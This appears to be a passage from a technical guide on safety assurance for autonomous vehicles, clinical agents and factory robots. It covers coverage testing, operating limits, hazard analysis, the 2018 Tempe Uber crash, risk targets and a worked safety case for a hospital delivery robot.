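# Safety assurance for autonomous agents in transport, healthcare and manufacturing

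## How assuring an autonomous agent differs from testing conventional software

Safety assurance means showing, with argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Engineers have done this for decades for aircraft, railway signals, infusion pumps and factory presses, and much of their method depends on specifying beforehand what the system should do. That is hard for driverless cars, clinical AI systems and newer industrial robots, because they choose their own actions, often in places their designers never saw, and much of their behaviour comes from training on data.

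An *autonomous agent* is a system that selects and carries out actions in the world without a person deciding each one. Examples include a driverless taxi and a program that renews repeat prescriptions without a doctor signing each one. *Conventional software* is software whose required behaviour somebody has written out in advance, so a tester can check each output against it. An example is the code that lowers an airliner's landing gear when the pilot moves a lever. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from written rules, such as the neural network that finds people in a camera image. Most autonomous agents contain plenty of both conventional software and learned components.

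When an autonomous agent takes over from a person, nobody can any longer count on a qualified human to respond safely to an unusual situation, as Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026) point out in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*. The developers have to argue in advance that the agent will handle such situations by itself.

### Harm, hazards and failures

*Harm* means injury to people, or damage to property or the environment. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of the environment. A car whose brakes have failed is in a hazardous state even on an empty road, but harm follows only if somebody is in front of it. *Risk* combines the probability of harm with its severity, so a crushing injury once in a thousand years may be a greater risk than a bruise every week.

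*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) provides a common vocabulary for events inside the machine. A *failure* occurs when the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a *fault* is the known or supposed cause of the error. Suppose the programmer of an infusion pump typed a wrong conversion factor for one drug. The fault lies dormant until a nurse selects that drug. The pump then computes a wrong rate (the error), and when its motor turns at that rate, the patient gets the wrong dose (the failure). A second check on the rate could catch the error before it affected the patient, and many errors never cause a failure.

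Avižienis and colleagues add that a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification did not properly describe what the system was for. With autonomous agents, this is a larger worry than the system departing from its specification.

### Levels of autonomy

The usual scale for automation in cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an engineering society that writes vehicle standards. It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5. At Level 1 the car gives continuous help with steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the person still drives and watches the road. *Levels of Automation*, a plain-language version from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, describes Level 3 as the system driving while a person stays ready to take over when prompted. At Level 4 the car needs no human driver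 within a limited service area, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere. The level describes the roles that the design gives the person and the system, not how well they perform them. SAE International notes that a driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the driver's role.

Surgery has similar scales of autonomy. In the review *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* (2021), a Level 0 robot makes no decisions, and most commercial robots were at that level. A Level 2 robot can perform one surgical task by itself, and a Level 4 robot can plan and carry out a sequence of them. *Medical robotics* (Yang et al., 2017) uses a scale that goes up to Level 5 and identifies a legal problem at that level. A Level 5 robot is practising medicine as well as being a medical device, but the US Food and Drug Administration regulates only devices and leaves medical practice to the profession.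 A factory scale might start with a fenced arm that repeats a taught path, move on to an arm that slows down when people approach, and end with a mobile robot that chooses its own route and next job.

### How engineers check conventional software

Aviation has one of the strictest regimes for conventional software. Its main standard is DO-178C. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) recognises the standard as one acceptable way to meet the agency's rules. DO-178C grades software by how bad its failure would be, with level A for functions whose failure could be catastrophic. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the testing scheme. It was written for the previous edition, DO-178B, but the coverage rules below still hold.

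Conventional software testing starts with a finite list of verifiable requirements. Engineers break the high-level requirements down into detailed ones and write code for each. Testers write test cases from the requirements, covering normal and abnormal inputs, and reviewers confirm that every requirement has its tests. The team then performs *structural coverage analysis* by running those same tests and recording which parts of the code they exercise. If no test reaches a piece of code, a test or requirement may be missing, or the program may contain a function that nobody asked for.

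The guidance to the standard rules out closing such a gap by reading the untested code and writing a test that runs it. Someone who writes a test from the code tends to assume that whatever the code does is correct, and has no way to notice a requirement that the programmer forgot.

The level determines how thoroughly the tests must exercise the code. Level C software needs *statement coverage*, in which every line runs at least once. Level B adds *decision coverage*, in which every yes-or-no decision comes out both ways. Level A adds *modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC), in which the tests show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. A single decision from a factory press illustrates the differences: stop if the gate is open *or* someone has pressed the emergency button.

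| Coverage | Smallest set of tests (gate open, button pressed) | A coding mistake that would still pass |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | yes/no, no/no | The code ignores the button |
| Condition/decision | yes/yes, no/no | "And" in place of "or" |
| MC/DC | yes/no, no/yes, no/no | "One or the other, but not both" |
| Every combination | all four | None in this decision |

Even the demanding MC/DC criterion can miss the mistake in the third row, which would keep the press running if the gate was open and a worker also hit the button. Testing every combination would catch it, but a decision with *n* inputs then needs 2ⁿ tests, while MC/DC can need as few as *n* + 1. Hayhurst and colleagues report two decisions with 36 or more conditions in five level A units on 1995 airliners. Testing every combination of 36 independent inputs would take about 69 billion tests, or nearly 22 years at a hundred tests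 a second, while MC/DC might need 37 tests.

A pass shows that the program gave the required answer for each requirement at the inputs tried, and that the tests exercised every part of the code. To predict what the program will do with other inputs, engineers rely on being able to read the code. If a pump should reject any dose above 50 units, and a reviewer can see that one comparison does the rejecting, then tests at 49, 50 and 51 are good grounds for believing that it will reject 1,000, though neither the tests nor the code shows that 50 is the right limit. Hayhurst and colleagues are cautious even about extending test results to untried inputs, and call conclusions about software quality "fraught with danger" unless someone has tested every possible input.

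### Why the method does not carry over

The difficulty begins with the first step, listing the requirements. "Stop for pedestrians" is hard to specify because someone has to define a pedestrian. The definition presumably covers a person on foot, but it also has to cover a person in a wheelchair, a child in a dinosaur costume, a worker halfway out of a manhole and somebody lying in the road. It should exclude a life-size photograph on the side of a bus. Nobody knows how to translate these descriptions by hand into the brightness of pixels. Whether a prescription is "fit for renewal" is also hard to specify. A clinic can write rules about the last blood pressure reading and about drugs that interact. But if a patient mentions feeling dizzy on the stairs, or the pharmacy record shows a two-month gap, a doctor would want to ask a question that no rule contains.

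Developers therefore supply examples instead of a definition. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for three aerospace manufacturers, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) that the intended behaviour then emerges implicitly from training rather than from "shall" statements. Engineers also cannot trace a requirement to the part of the network that implements it, because a trained network stores its behaviour in numbers called weights, which people cannot interpret. If the network misses a pedestrian, the failure is obvious, but there is no wrong line of code to correct. The cause may be something missing from the training images, which makes the assurance of training data a subject of its own.

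Code coverage also gives an auditor almost no information about how well a neural network has been tested, though it is of some use for the landing gear code. A neural network runs on a short routine that multiplies inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes them to the next layer. Much the same instructions run whether the camera is facing a toddler or a wall. Bezzecchi and colleagues observe that a single test case can reach 100% coverage.

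People sometimes blame randomness for this difference, but it does not seem to be the cause, since engineers can freeze a trained network and make it repeat its outputs exactly. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the page of the European committee that is drafting a standard for machine learning in aircraft, refers to the "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" of AI systems. Bezzecchi and colleagues disagree, arguing that once a model's training has finished, its outputs are neither random nor unpredictable, and similar inputs get consistent responses. The difference is that a reviewer can read conventional code to see why a correct result on one input should hold for another, whereas a trained network offers no readable reason to expect that a correct answer on one image will carry over to an odd one.

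An autonomous agent will meet unusual inputs because its environment is open. The landing gear code has a fixed set of inputs with known ranges, but an agent on a street does not. Hodge and colleagues describe environments that designers have only partly specified, or do not know at all, when they build the system. They criticise ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of road vehicle electronics, for being designed around deterministic software and boundaries fixed in advance. Hazards can also depend on combinations of conditions. An obstacle in one position may be harmless unless other obstacles stand in particular places, so checking conditions one at a time can miss the hazard.

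An agent's actions also affect the situations it faces next. A car that brakes half a second late ends up closer to the van in front, a position that may hardly occur in the recordings of careful drivers it was trained on. Replaying old recordings will not reveal this problem, because they show only what happened after the other driver braked on time. In healthcare, the effect is slower and perhaps harder to notice. An agent that renews a prescription without calling the patient in also removes the appointment at which a blood test would have shown that the drug was doing damage. Each output might look reasonable on its own, so testers have to judge whole sequences of actions and consequences, which far outnumber single inputs.

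It is also harder to know what to retest after an update. When a programmer changes one conventional routine, the links between requirements, code and tests show which tests to repeat. Retraining can shift every weight in a network at once, so an update meant to improve the detection of cyclists at dusk might weaken the detection of people with umbrellas at noon. If the operator updates the whole fleet at once, every vehicle gets the new weakness. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the FAA is responding for now by concentrating its first approvals on models that stay fixed once in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants a fresh impact analysis even when only the computer running the model changes.

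### A gate switch and a person

Two safety functions in the same factory show how different the tasks are. The first stops a press if its gate is open. A sound design might put two switches on the gate and let the press run only when both read closed. A technician can try all four combinations of inputs in a minute. They can then cut a wire to confirm that a broken connection also stops the press, and time how long the press takes to stop. The technician then knows how the interlock responds to every input it can receive, as long as its parts keep working.

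The second requirement, for a robot arm that works without a fence beside an assembly bench, is about as long as the first: if a person is within a metre, stop. Suppose the input is a small camera image, 640 by 480 pixels in 256 shades of grey. The number of possible images has about 740,000 digits. Nearly all of them are meaningless noise, and no one can write a rule that picks out the ones with a person in them. So the team trains a network and tests it on, say, 10,000 images of people, and it detects the person in 9,990 of them, or 99.9%. If the ten misses were scattered at random, that rate might be tolerable with a second sensor as backup. But if all ten show somebody crouching behind a pallet, the robot may fail almost every time a worker crouches there. Hodge and colleagues criticise validation by average scores on fixed datasets because the averages hide local failures of this kind.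 There are also statistical limits on how much any such count can prove.

Sometimes a factory doesn't need a system that can recognise people. A laser scanner can stop the arm for any object within a metre, and engineers can check it much as they check the gate. The drawback is that the arm halts for every passing trolley. A car in city traffic can't use the same approach, because it would hardly move.

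### What still works

Much of the older method still applies, because an autonomous agent also has brakes, power supplies, processors, an operating system and emergency stops that engineers can assure as before. The draft aviation standard, as its drafters presented it in SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), separates the trained model and the data processing it needs from the ordinary hardware and software, which stay under the standards that already cover them. Engineers can also run some conventional tests on the model itself, such as checking whether the vehicle's computer reproduces the outputs that the network gave on the machine where they trained it.

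Aviation has mostly kept machine learning out of dangerous functions. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept no machine learning at assurance levels A and B. A notable early case at the FAA was a small network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to a pilot, a level D function. Developers may not use the draft standard for anything above level C. SAE International and EUROCAE were aiming to finish it by June 2026, but EUROCAE now lists 31 December. Makers of driverless cars can't keep machine learning out of dangerous functions, because their cars must detect pedestrians. Failure to do so kills people, and nobody can write the rules for detecting them by hand.

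Conventional testing can miss hazards too. The press interlock is safe only if a closed gate means an empty press. If a fitter steps inside to clear a jam and pulls the gate shut behind them, the software will let the press run, and it will still meet its requirement and pass every test on record. With a learned component, the gap between what people wrote down and what they meant is much wider and harder to find by reading.

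No single kind of test can show that an autonomous agent is safe, so developers collect their evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. It is often drawn as a diagram linking each claim to its support. Developers also design for *fault tolerance*, the ability to stay safe after a part has failed, for example by adding a simple monitor that can apply the brakes when the main system does not. They may also keep some *human oversight*, in which a person approves, supervises, assists or reviews the agent's actions. That person can supply some of the judgement that nobody managed to write down, provided they are still paying attention after hours without a problem.

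## Setting the operating limits, the hazards and the acceptable risk

Before developers can argue that an autonomous agent is safe, they have to decide where it will operate, identify how it could hurt people there, and decide how much risk is acceptable. These steps affect each other. For example, if a car handles snow badly and the developers can't fix the problem, they can remove most of the hazard by keeping the car in the depot when it snows.

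### Writing the operating limits

*Operating limits* are the conditions in which the agent may act. For vehicles the usual term is *operational design domain*. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, includes restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, along with features that the road or the traffic must have or lack. Clinical agents and robots need the same kind of list, with different entries. Plausible limits for one agent of each kind might be:

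| | Driverless shuttle | Agent that renews prescriptions | Robot arm at a shared bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry passengers on mapped streets in one district | Renew repeat prescriptions for drugs on an approved list | Move gearbox covers from a rack to the bench |
| Ceiling | 25 mph | Same drug and dose as last time, for 90 days | 8 kg, including the gripper |
| People | Seated passengers, pedestrians, cyclists | Adults under 75 who are not pregnant | One trained worker inside the marked area |
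| Excluded | Snow, heavy rain, roadworks | New symptoms, overdue blood tests | Sharp parts, visitors |

It is hard to know how much detail the operating limits should include. Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026), in *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, describe an office robot whose limits mention "walls" and "doors" but not what they are made of. Some may be glass, which a laser scanner can fail to detect. For a shuttle bus in a pedestrian area, they would list children and adults separately. But each extra distinction multiplies the combinations to analyse. Ten conditions with three possible values each give 59,049 combinations.

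Operating limits can also have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a program that looks for tumours in scans and is valid only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because its training data covered only those ages. A busy radiologist could easily assume that it was also valid for a patient of 55.

### Noticing that the agent has left its limits

Some limits are easy to enforce. Software can prevent a shuttle from starting anywhere off its map. But rain can begin halfway through a journey and put a vehicle outside its limits, and *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) treats leaving the limits as inevitable on open roads. In its example, an automated truck that runs between depots has to measure each condition correctly and compare it with the permitted range. If a condition is out of range, the truck has to manoeuvre into a *fallback state*, the state a system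 moves to when it cannot continue safely. For a vehicle, that usually means stopping somewhere safe.

Often the agent cannot measure the condition directly. A car may have no instrument that gives rainfall in millimetres per hour, but it has a sensor that controls the wipers. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the car uses the switch to fast wiping as the edge of its limits. This is acceptable because the wipers speed up before the rain reaches the permitted maximum. Hawkins and colleagues also suggest leaving a margin. A drone that can fly in winds up to 15 km/h, with gusts up to 20, might stop flying when the wind reaches 12 km/h. It would then stay on the ground on some days when it could have flown safely.

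An agent may also cross a sharp boundary repeatedly. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) gives the example of a car that may drive itself only while the network delay is below 250 milliseconds. If the delay hovers around that value, the car could leave and re-enter its limits many times a minute. One remedy from Hawkins and colleagues is to treat the agent as outside its limits for a minimum period after each exit. An undetected exit is worse, because if something else then goes wrong, the teleoperation paper warns, whether the car can still stop safely may depend on luck.

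An agent can also be within its written limits and still meet something it never learned. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, illustrate this with road signs. A European sign is within the limits of a car built for Europe, but the car's network may not have learned it, either because the sign is rare and the training images included too few examples, or because of the settings developers chose for training. A check on the car's location would deal with a Chinese sign, which is outside the limits, but not with these cases. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) describes the general problem that the boundaries engineers write for a whole vehicle do not always match the boundaries of the data its learned components can handle. Developers can train a second network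 to flag unfamiliar inputs, but *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) leaves such detectors out of its method because they would need assurance and operating limits of their own.

The prescription agent's problem is missing information. It can read the patient's age and drug from the record and check both exactly, but it cannot detect that the patient started taking supermarket ibuprofen last month unless somebody asks. An empty field in the record does not mean the answer is no, so a sensible design would question the patient at every renewal and pass the case to a clinician if the patient did not reply.

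### Finding hazards, including those with nothing broken

In classical hazard analysis, engineers mostly work out what happens when something breaks. In a *failure modes and effects analysis*, they go through the parts one by one. For example, the switch on a press gate could stick in the closed position, and the press would then run with the gate open. In a *fault tree analysis*, they start from the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If the press has two gate switches that stick independently, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of being stuck, the chance that both are stuck is 1 in 100 million.

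These methods suit the press well. They are less useful for a driverless car, which can hit someone even when every part works as intended. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, covers hazards from malfunctions. A companion standard, ISO 21448, covers the *safety of the intended functionality*, which concerns harm that arises because the design was not good enough for the situation or because people misused the system in a way the developers could have foreseen. The European Commission makes a similar distinction in the 2022 regulation, where "operational safety" concerns hazards that arise without a system fault, such as a missed detection, fog, or low sun shining into a camera.

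ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system handles them safely. For an automated car, a pedestrian on a marked crossing at noon is probably a known safe scenario. If the developers find that low sun hides pedestrians from the camera, they have a known unsafe scenario, and they can add a radar, slow the car down or exclude those conditions from the operating limits. They have to look for unknown unsafe scenarios by driving, simulating and asking people with different experience. Each one they find becomes a known problem they can work on. Unknown safe scenarios are odd situations that the car would handle safely, but the developers cannot count them as evidence of safety.

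No search will find every hazard, and Hawkins and colleagues accept that an urban street has too many possible scenarios to list in full. They examine each point where the agent makes a decision. For a robot that may have an object in its path, they record whether the object is there, whether the robot has detected it, and what the robot could do next. The obvious danger is that the robot misses an object and continues at full speed, but stopping can also be hazardous because a stationary robot may block a corridor. An agent can also perceive a situation correctly and still make an unsafe choice. For example, an insulin pump could detect a rise in blood sugar and leave the dose unchanged.

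### Looking for unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, treats accidents as a problem of control. Analysts first decide which losses and hazards matter. They then diagram the system's human and automatic controllers, with the commands each one gives and the feedback it receives. For every command, they consider what happens if it is missing, comes when it should not, comes too early or too late, or ends too soon or goes on too long. Finally, they work out how each unsafe case could arise.

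Suppose a factory has an arm on a wheeled base, which brings parts to a worker at a bench. A short table for three of its commands might look like this:

| Command | Missing | Given when unsafe | Too early or too late | Ends too soon or lasts too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the arm | The worker reaches in for a dropped bolt and the arm keeps moving | The arm stops while pressing a hand against the bench, and holds it there | The arm stops only after it has hit the worker | The arm restarts while the worker is crouching out of the scanner's view |
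| Open the gripper | The worker pulls at a part that the gripper still holds | The part is above the worker's foot | The gripper opens before the worker has hold of the part | The gripper opens halfway and the part slips out later |
| Drive the base | The robot stays parked across a fire exit | The arm is still stretched out over the bench | The base sets off after the worker has stepped into its path | The base overshoots and pins the worker against the bench |

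Most of these cases can occur when every part is working. A stop command is usually considered safe, but an arm that locks in position when it stops can keep a hand trapped. This leads to a new requirement that the arm must back away or go limp after contact. For the crouching worker, the analysts would ask why the arm restarted. If the scanner doesn't cover the space below bench height, it can't detect the worker there, and the controller treats the area as empty. The designers could scan closer to the floor, or require the worker to press a button outside the area before the arm can move again.

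STPA gives no probabilities, so it does not show how often the base will overshoot. Its results also depend on the diagram, so if the analysts forget that a cleaner comes through at night, the table will omit any hazards involving the cleaner.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was on a mapped test route, and the street was dry with working street lights. Uber allowed testing at up to 45 mph, by day or night, in most weather short of heavy rain or snow. The car was within all these limits, and its driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

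It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before it hit her. It never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No prediction |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between standing still and travelling along the next lane |
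| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path |

Each time the software reclassified the woman walking steadily across the road, it stopped using its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. It also did not treat crossing the road as a possible goal for a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could have predicted from her movement alone that she would cross, but only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian.

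The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard or the safety driver time to take over, but the car did not alert the driver when the delay began. After the delay, the system would brake as hard as its settings allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow down gently, rather than brake hard to make the impact less severe. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

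The permitted braking would have been enough if it had started earlier. Deceleration was limited to 7 metres per second squared and could increase by no more than 5 metres per second cubed. Braking at those limits would stop a car from 45 mph in about 42 metres. The car was travelling at about that speed 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was still about 74 metres away.

Two other layers of protection were missing that night. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber's system switched it off while driving the car, partly because Volvo's radars and Uber's used the same frequencies. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The other layer was the safety driver, who was streaming a television show on a phone. She looked down about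 6 seconds before the crash and up again about a second before it. Uber had cut the crew of each car from two people to one the previous autumn.

The NTSB named the driver's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen the impact. It listed as contributing factors Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of its drivers, Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, and the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs.

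This was a known, unsafe scenario, and Uber relied on one person's attention to cover it. Its fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its safety drivers told investigators that they met people crossing away from crosswalks, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for it. Analysts using an STPA table with a row for "brake" would probably have found the one-second delay under "too late" and identified the missing alert as missing feedback to the driver, though this is easier to see in hindsight.

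Uber removed the delay, kept Volvo's braking active, and changed the software so that it retained an object's history and could predict crossings anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version started braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the collision. The company also narrowed its operating limits. When the NTSB published its report, Uber was testing only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 mph.

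### Ways to set a target

Finding and reducing hazards always leaves some risk, and someone must decide how much is acceptable. Hawkins and colleagues assume that "sufficiently safe" has already been defined. They note that defining it requires weighing new risks against benefits, and considering ethics and people's different tolerance for risk from machines. They also observe that the people who accept the risk are often not the ones who bear it. For example, automotive engineers decide what risk is tolerable for passengers and other road users.

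Factories often use absolute failure rates. IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, has four *safety integrity levels*. For a function that works continuously, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 requires fewer than one in 100 million. ISO 26262 has its own grades, A to D, based on how bad the harm would be, how often the situation arises and whether the driver could control it. If there is no driver, the last factor cannot lower the grade. These levels work for an emergency stop circuit, but they would not have prevented the Tempe crash, because no circuit failed.

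The best-known numerical limit on acceptable risk comes from aviation, where regulators want any single failure condition that could destroy an airliner to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. They derived this from a historical rate of roughly one serious accident per million hours, with a tenth of those accidents due to aircraft systems. That gave an allowance of 10⁻⁷ per hour, which they divided among an assumed 100 catastrophic failure conditions.

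On a rough comparison, the aviation target looks about 330 times stricter than the 2025 US road death rate. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates 36,640 road deaths that year, or 1.10 per 100 million vehicle miles. NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) projects a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026. Assuming vehicles average 30 mph, 100 million miles take about 3.3 million hours, so the 2025 rate is about 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per vehicle hour, or one death in about 3 million hours.

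But the two figures aren't directly comparable. The road figure estimates actual deaths from every kind of crash, including those due to drink and speeding. The aviation figure is a design limit on one type of technical failure, and it counts events, however many people each one kills. Adding up the limits for all 100 failure conditions shrinks the gap from 330 times to about three. If each event killed 150 people, the limit would allow 1.5 × 10⁻⁵ deaths per flight hour, about 45 times the road figure. Anyone who promises that a car will be "as safe as a plane" should specify whether they are counting deaths or failure events, and from which causes.

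British safety law uses a different kind of target. Employers must reduce risk until it is *as low as reasonably practicable*, which means adopting a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. This applies even if the system already meets a fixed failure rate. Suppose a second scanner on the robot arm costs £3,000 and, over ten years of use, removes a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing somebody. That prevents 0.001 deaths on average, a benefit of £2,000 if preventing a death is worth £2 million. The scanner costs more than that, but not grossly more, so the factory should probably fit it.

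In medicine, much larger risks are acceptable if the benefit is large enough. A drug that damages the liver of one patient in a thousand may be a good treatment for a deadly cancer but a bad one for hay fever. For the prescription agent, the benefit is fewer patients running out of tablets, and the risk is renewing a drug that a doctor would have stopped. This comparison is easier to defend than the one for robotaxis, because the same patients stand to gain and lose, whereas a pedestrian gets nothing from somebody else's robotaxi ride.

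### Is "better than the average human" good enough?

Many people would set the acceptable risk for driverless cars by comparing them with human drivers. The European Commission took a similar approach in 2022, when it defined unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. A robotaxi that stays on slow city streets in good weather should therefore be compared with people driving on those streets in that weather. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected that the draft rules let manufacturers define the acceptance criteria for their own vehicles, and argued that authorities should set them.

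Supporters of early use point to the lives it could save. If driverless cars covered a tenth of US miles with a death rate 20% below the human average, there would be about 730 fewer deaths a year, based on the 2025 death toll. Each year spent waiting for a nearly perfect car would then mean roughly that many more deaths. Human drivers also set a low standard. A reader who replied to Koopman in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* pointed out that most drivers commit moving violations every day, and asked whether many fewer deaths overall would not justify doing worse in a few rare situations.

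Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, is among those who criticize relying on the human average as a benchmark. One objection is that a lower death total can hide a shift in risk from one group to another. If human drivers killed 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians over some distance, and driverless cars killed 50 occupants and 30 pedestrians over the same distance, total deaths would be 20% lower but pedestrian deaths would be 50% higher. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so a car could beat it and still drive worse than a sober, attentive person. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) reports that draft UN rules set a higher bar, a "competent and careful human driver".

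A good average safety record does not excuse negligent driving, just as years of safe driving do not excuse a motorist who runs a red light. Koopman gives the example of Waymo, whose driverless taxis repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to pick up or drop off children. A recall in December 2025 did not fully fix the problem. Koopman cites a rough calculation that the taxis were perhaps ten times worse than human drivers at this task, although they had not hurt anyone. The school district in Austin, Texas, asked Waymo to stop operating during school bus hours, and Waymo refused.

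The argument that driverless cars save lives is a strong reply to anyone who wants them off the road until they drive better than people in every situation, but a much weaker reply to the school district. Waymo could have kept its taxis away from the buses, or parked them for a few hours a day, and still preserved most of the safety benefit it claims.

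## Building the safety case

Once a team has settled the operating limits, the hazards and the acceptable risk, it must show in a safety case that the agent stays within that risk. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965. They have since spread to cars, healthcare and high-rise buildings.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

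*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a property of something, such as "the robot stops before it hits anyone". Evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a set of test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. In this example, it would explain why a few hundred stops in a test hall are evidence of how the robot will behave in a hospital corridor.

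Safety cases often leave out the argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template for advanced AI models, which links evidence directly to the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack. Readers have to guess why the evidence is sufficient.

Some arguments rest on a comparison; for example, a hospital might argue that its robot bumps into people no more often than porters pushing trolleys do. Lee and colleagues point out that many of the human or automated systems that serve as baselines for AI never received formal certification. The hospital probably doesn't count trolley collisions either, so it would have to start.

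Engineers usually draw the safety case as a diagram in one of two notations. *Goal Structuring Notation* (GSN) puts each claim, called a goal, in a rectangle. A parallelogram holds the strategy for breaking a claim into smaller ones, a circle holds a piece of evidence, and a box with rounded ends holds context, such as the operating limits. Arrows run from each claim down to whatever supports it. *Claims-arguments-evidence* (CAE) uses only the three elements in its name. The main practical difference is that a GSN diagram may omit the strategy if the author thinks it is obvious, while CAE puts an argument between a claim and its support.

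### A delivery robot in a hospital

Suppose a hospital wants a wheeled robot to carry medicines and linen from the pharmacy to the wards. A small safety case for it might have nine nodes:

- **Claim:** The robot is acceptably safe for deliveries between the pharmacy and the wards.
  - **Context:** It works on three floors from 6 a.m. to 10 p.m., at up to 1 metre per second, among staff, patients and visitors.
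  - **Strategy:** Deal separately with each way the robot could hurt someone.
    - **Claim:** It stops before it hits a person standing in its path.
      - **Evidence:** In 500 braking tests it never needed more than 0.8 metres to stop. Its scanner triggers the brakes at 1.2 metres.
    - **Claim:** It clears the corridor within 20 seconds when an emergency bed has to pass.
      - **Evidence:** In 40 drills it never took longer than 15 seconds.
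    - **Claim:** Only authorised staff can open the medicine drawer.
      - **Evidence:** The drawer stayed locked in 300 attempts without a valid badge.

A reviewer should look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. This case has at least one of each kind, although it looks reasonable and a busy manager might sign it.

The braking evidence is weak because the team ran its tests on a dry floor, and cleaners mop the corridors every morning. The robot takes 0.3 seconds to react, so at 1 metre per second it travels 0.3 metres before it starts to brake. On a dry floor it slows at 1 metre per second squared and needs another 0.5 metres to stop. If a wet floor cuts the deceleration to 0.4, braking takes 1.25 metres and the total stopping distance is 1.55 metres. The robot would then hit a person 1.2 metres away at about half a metre per second.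 The robot can't detect a wet floor, so the simplest fix is to lower its top speed everywhere to 0.7 metres per second. It can then stop in about 0.82 metres on a wet floor. The team also has to repeat the tests on wet floors, because 0.4 was only an estimate.

The claim that the robot stops for people is also false in some cases. Its scanner sweeps a flat plane 20 centimetres above the floor. If a patient in a wheelchair has a plastered leg propped 50 centimetres above the floor, the beam passes underneath and the robot drives into the plaster. More braking tests would not help. The team needs a camera that covers the full height of the robot, and new tests with raised legs, drip stands and people bending down.

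The last defeater concerns the strategy. Dealing with every hazard on the list makes the robot safe only if the list is complete, and the team compiled the list with pharmacy staff. A porter would have told them that the robot sometimes takes the lift just as a patient is coming out of surgery. The team can repair the argument by adding a claim that the list is complete enough, supported by interviews with porters, cleaners and nurses and by a month's trial with an attendant. Some doubt will remain, as with any list of hazards.

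### SACE, UL 4600 and the BIG argument

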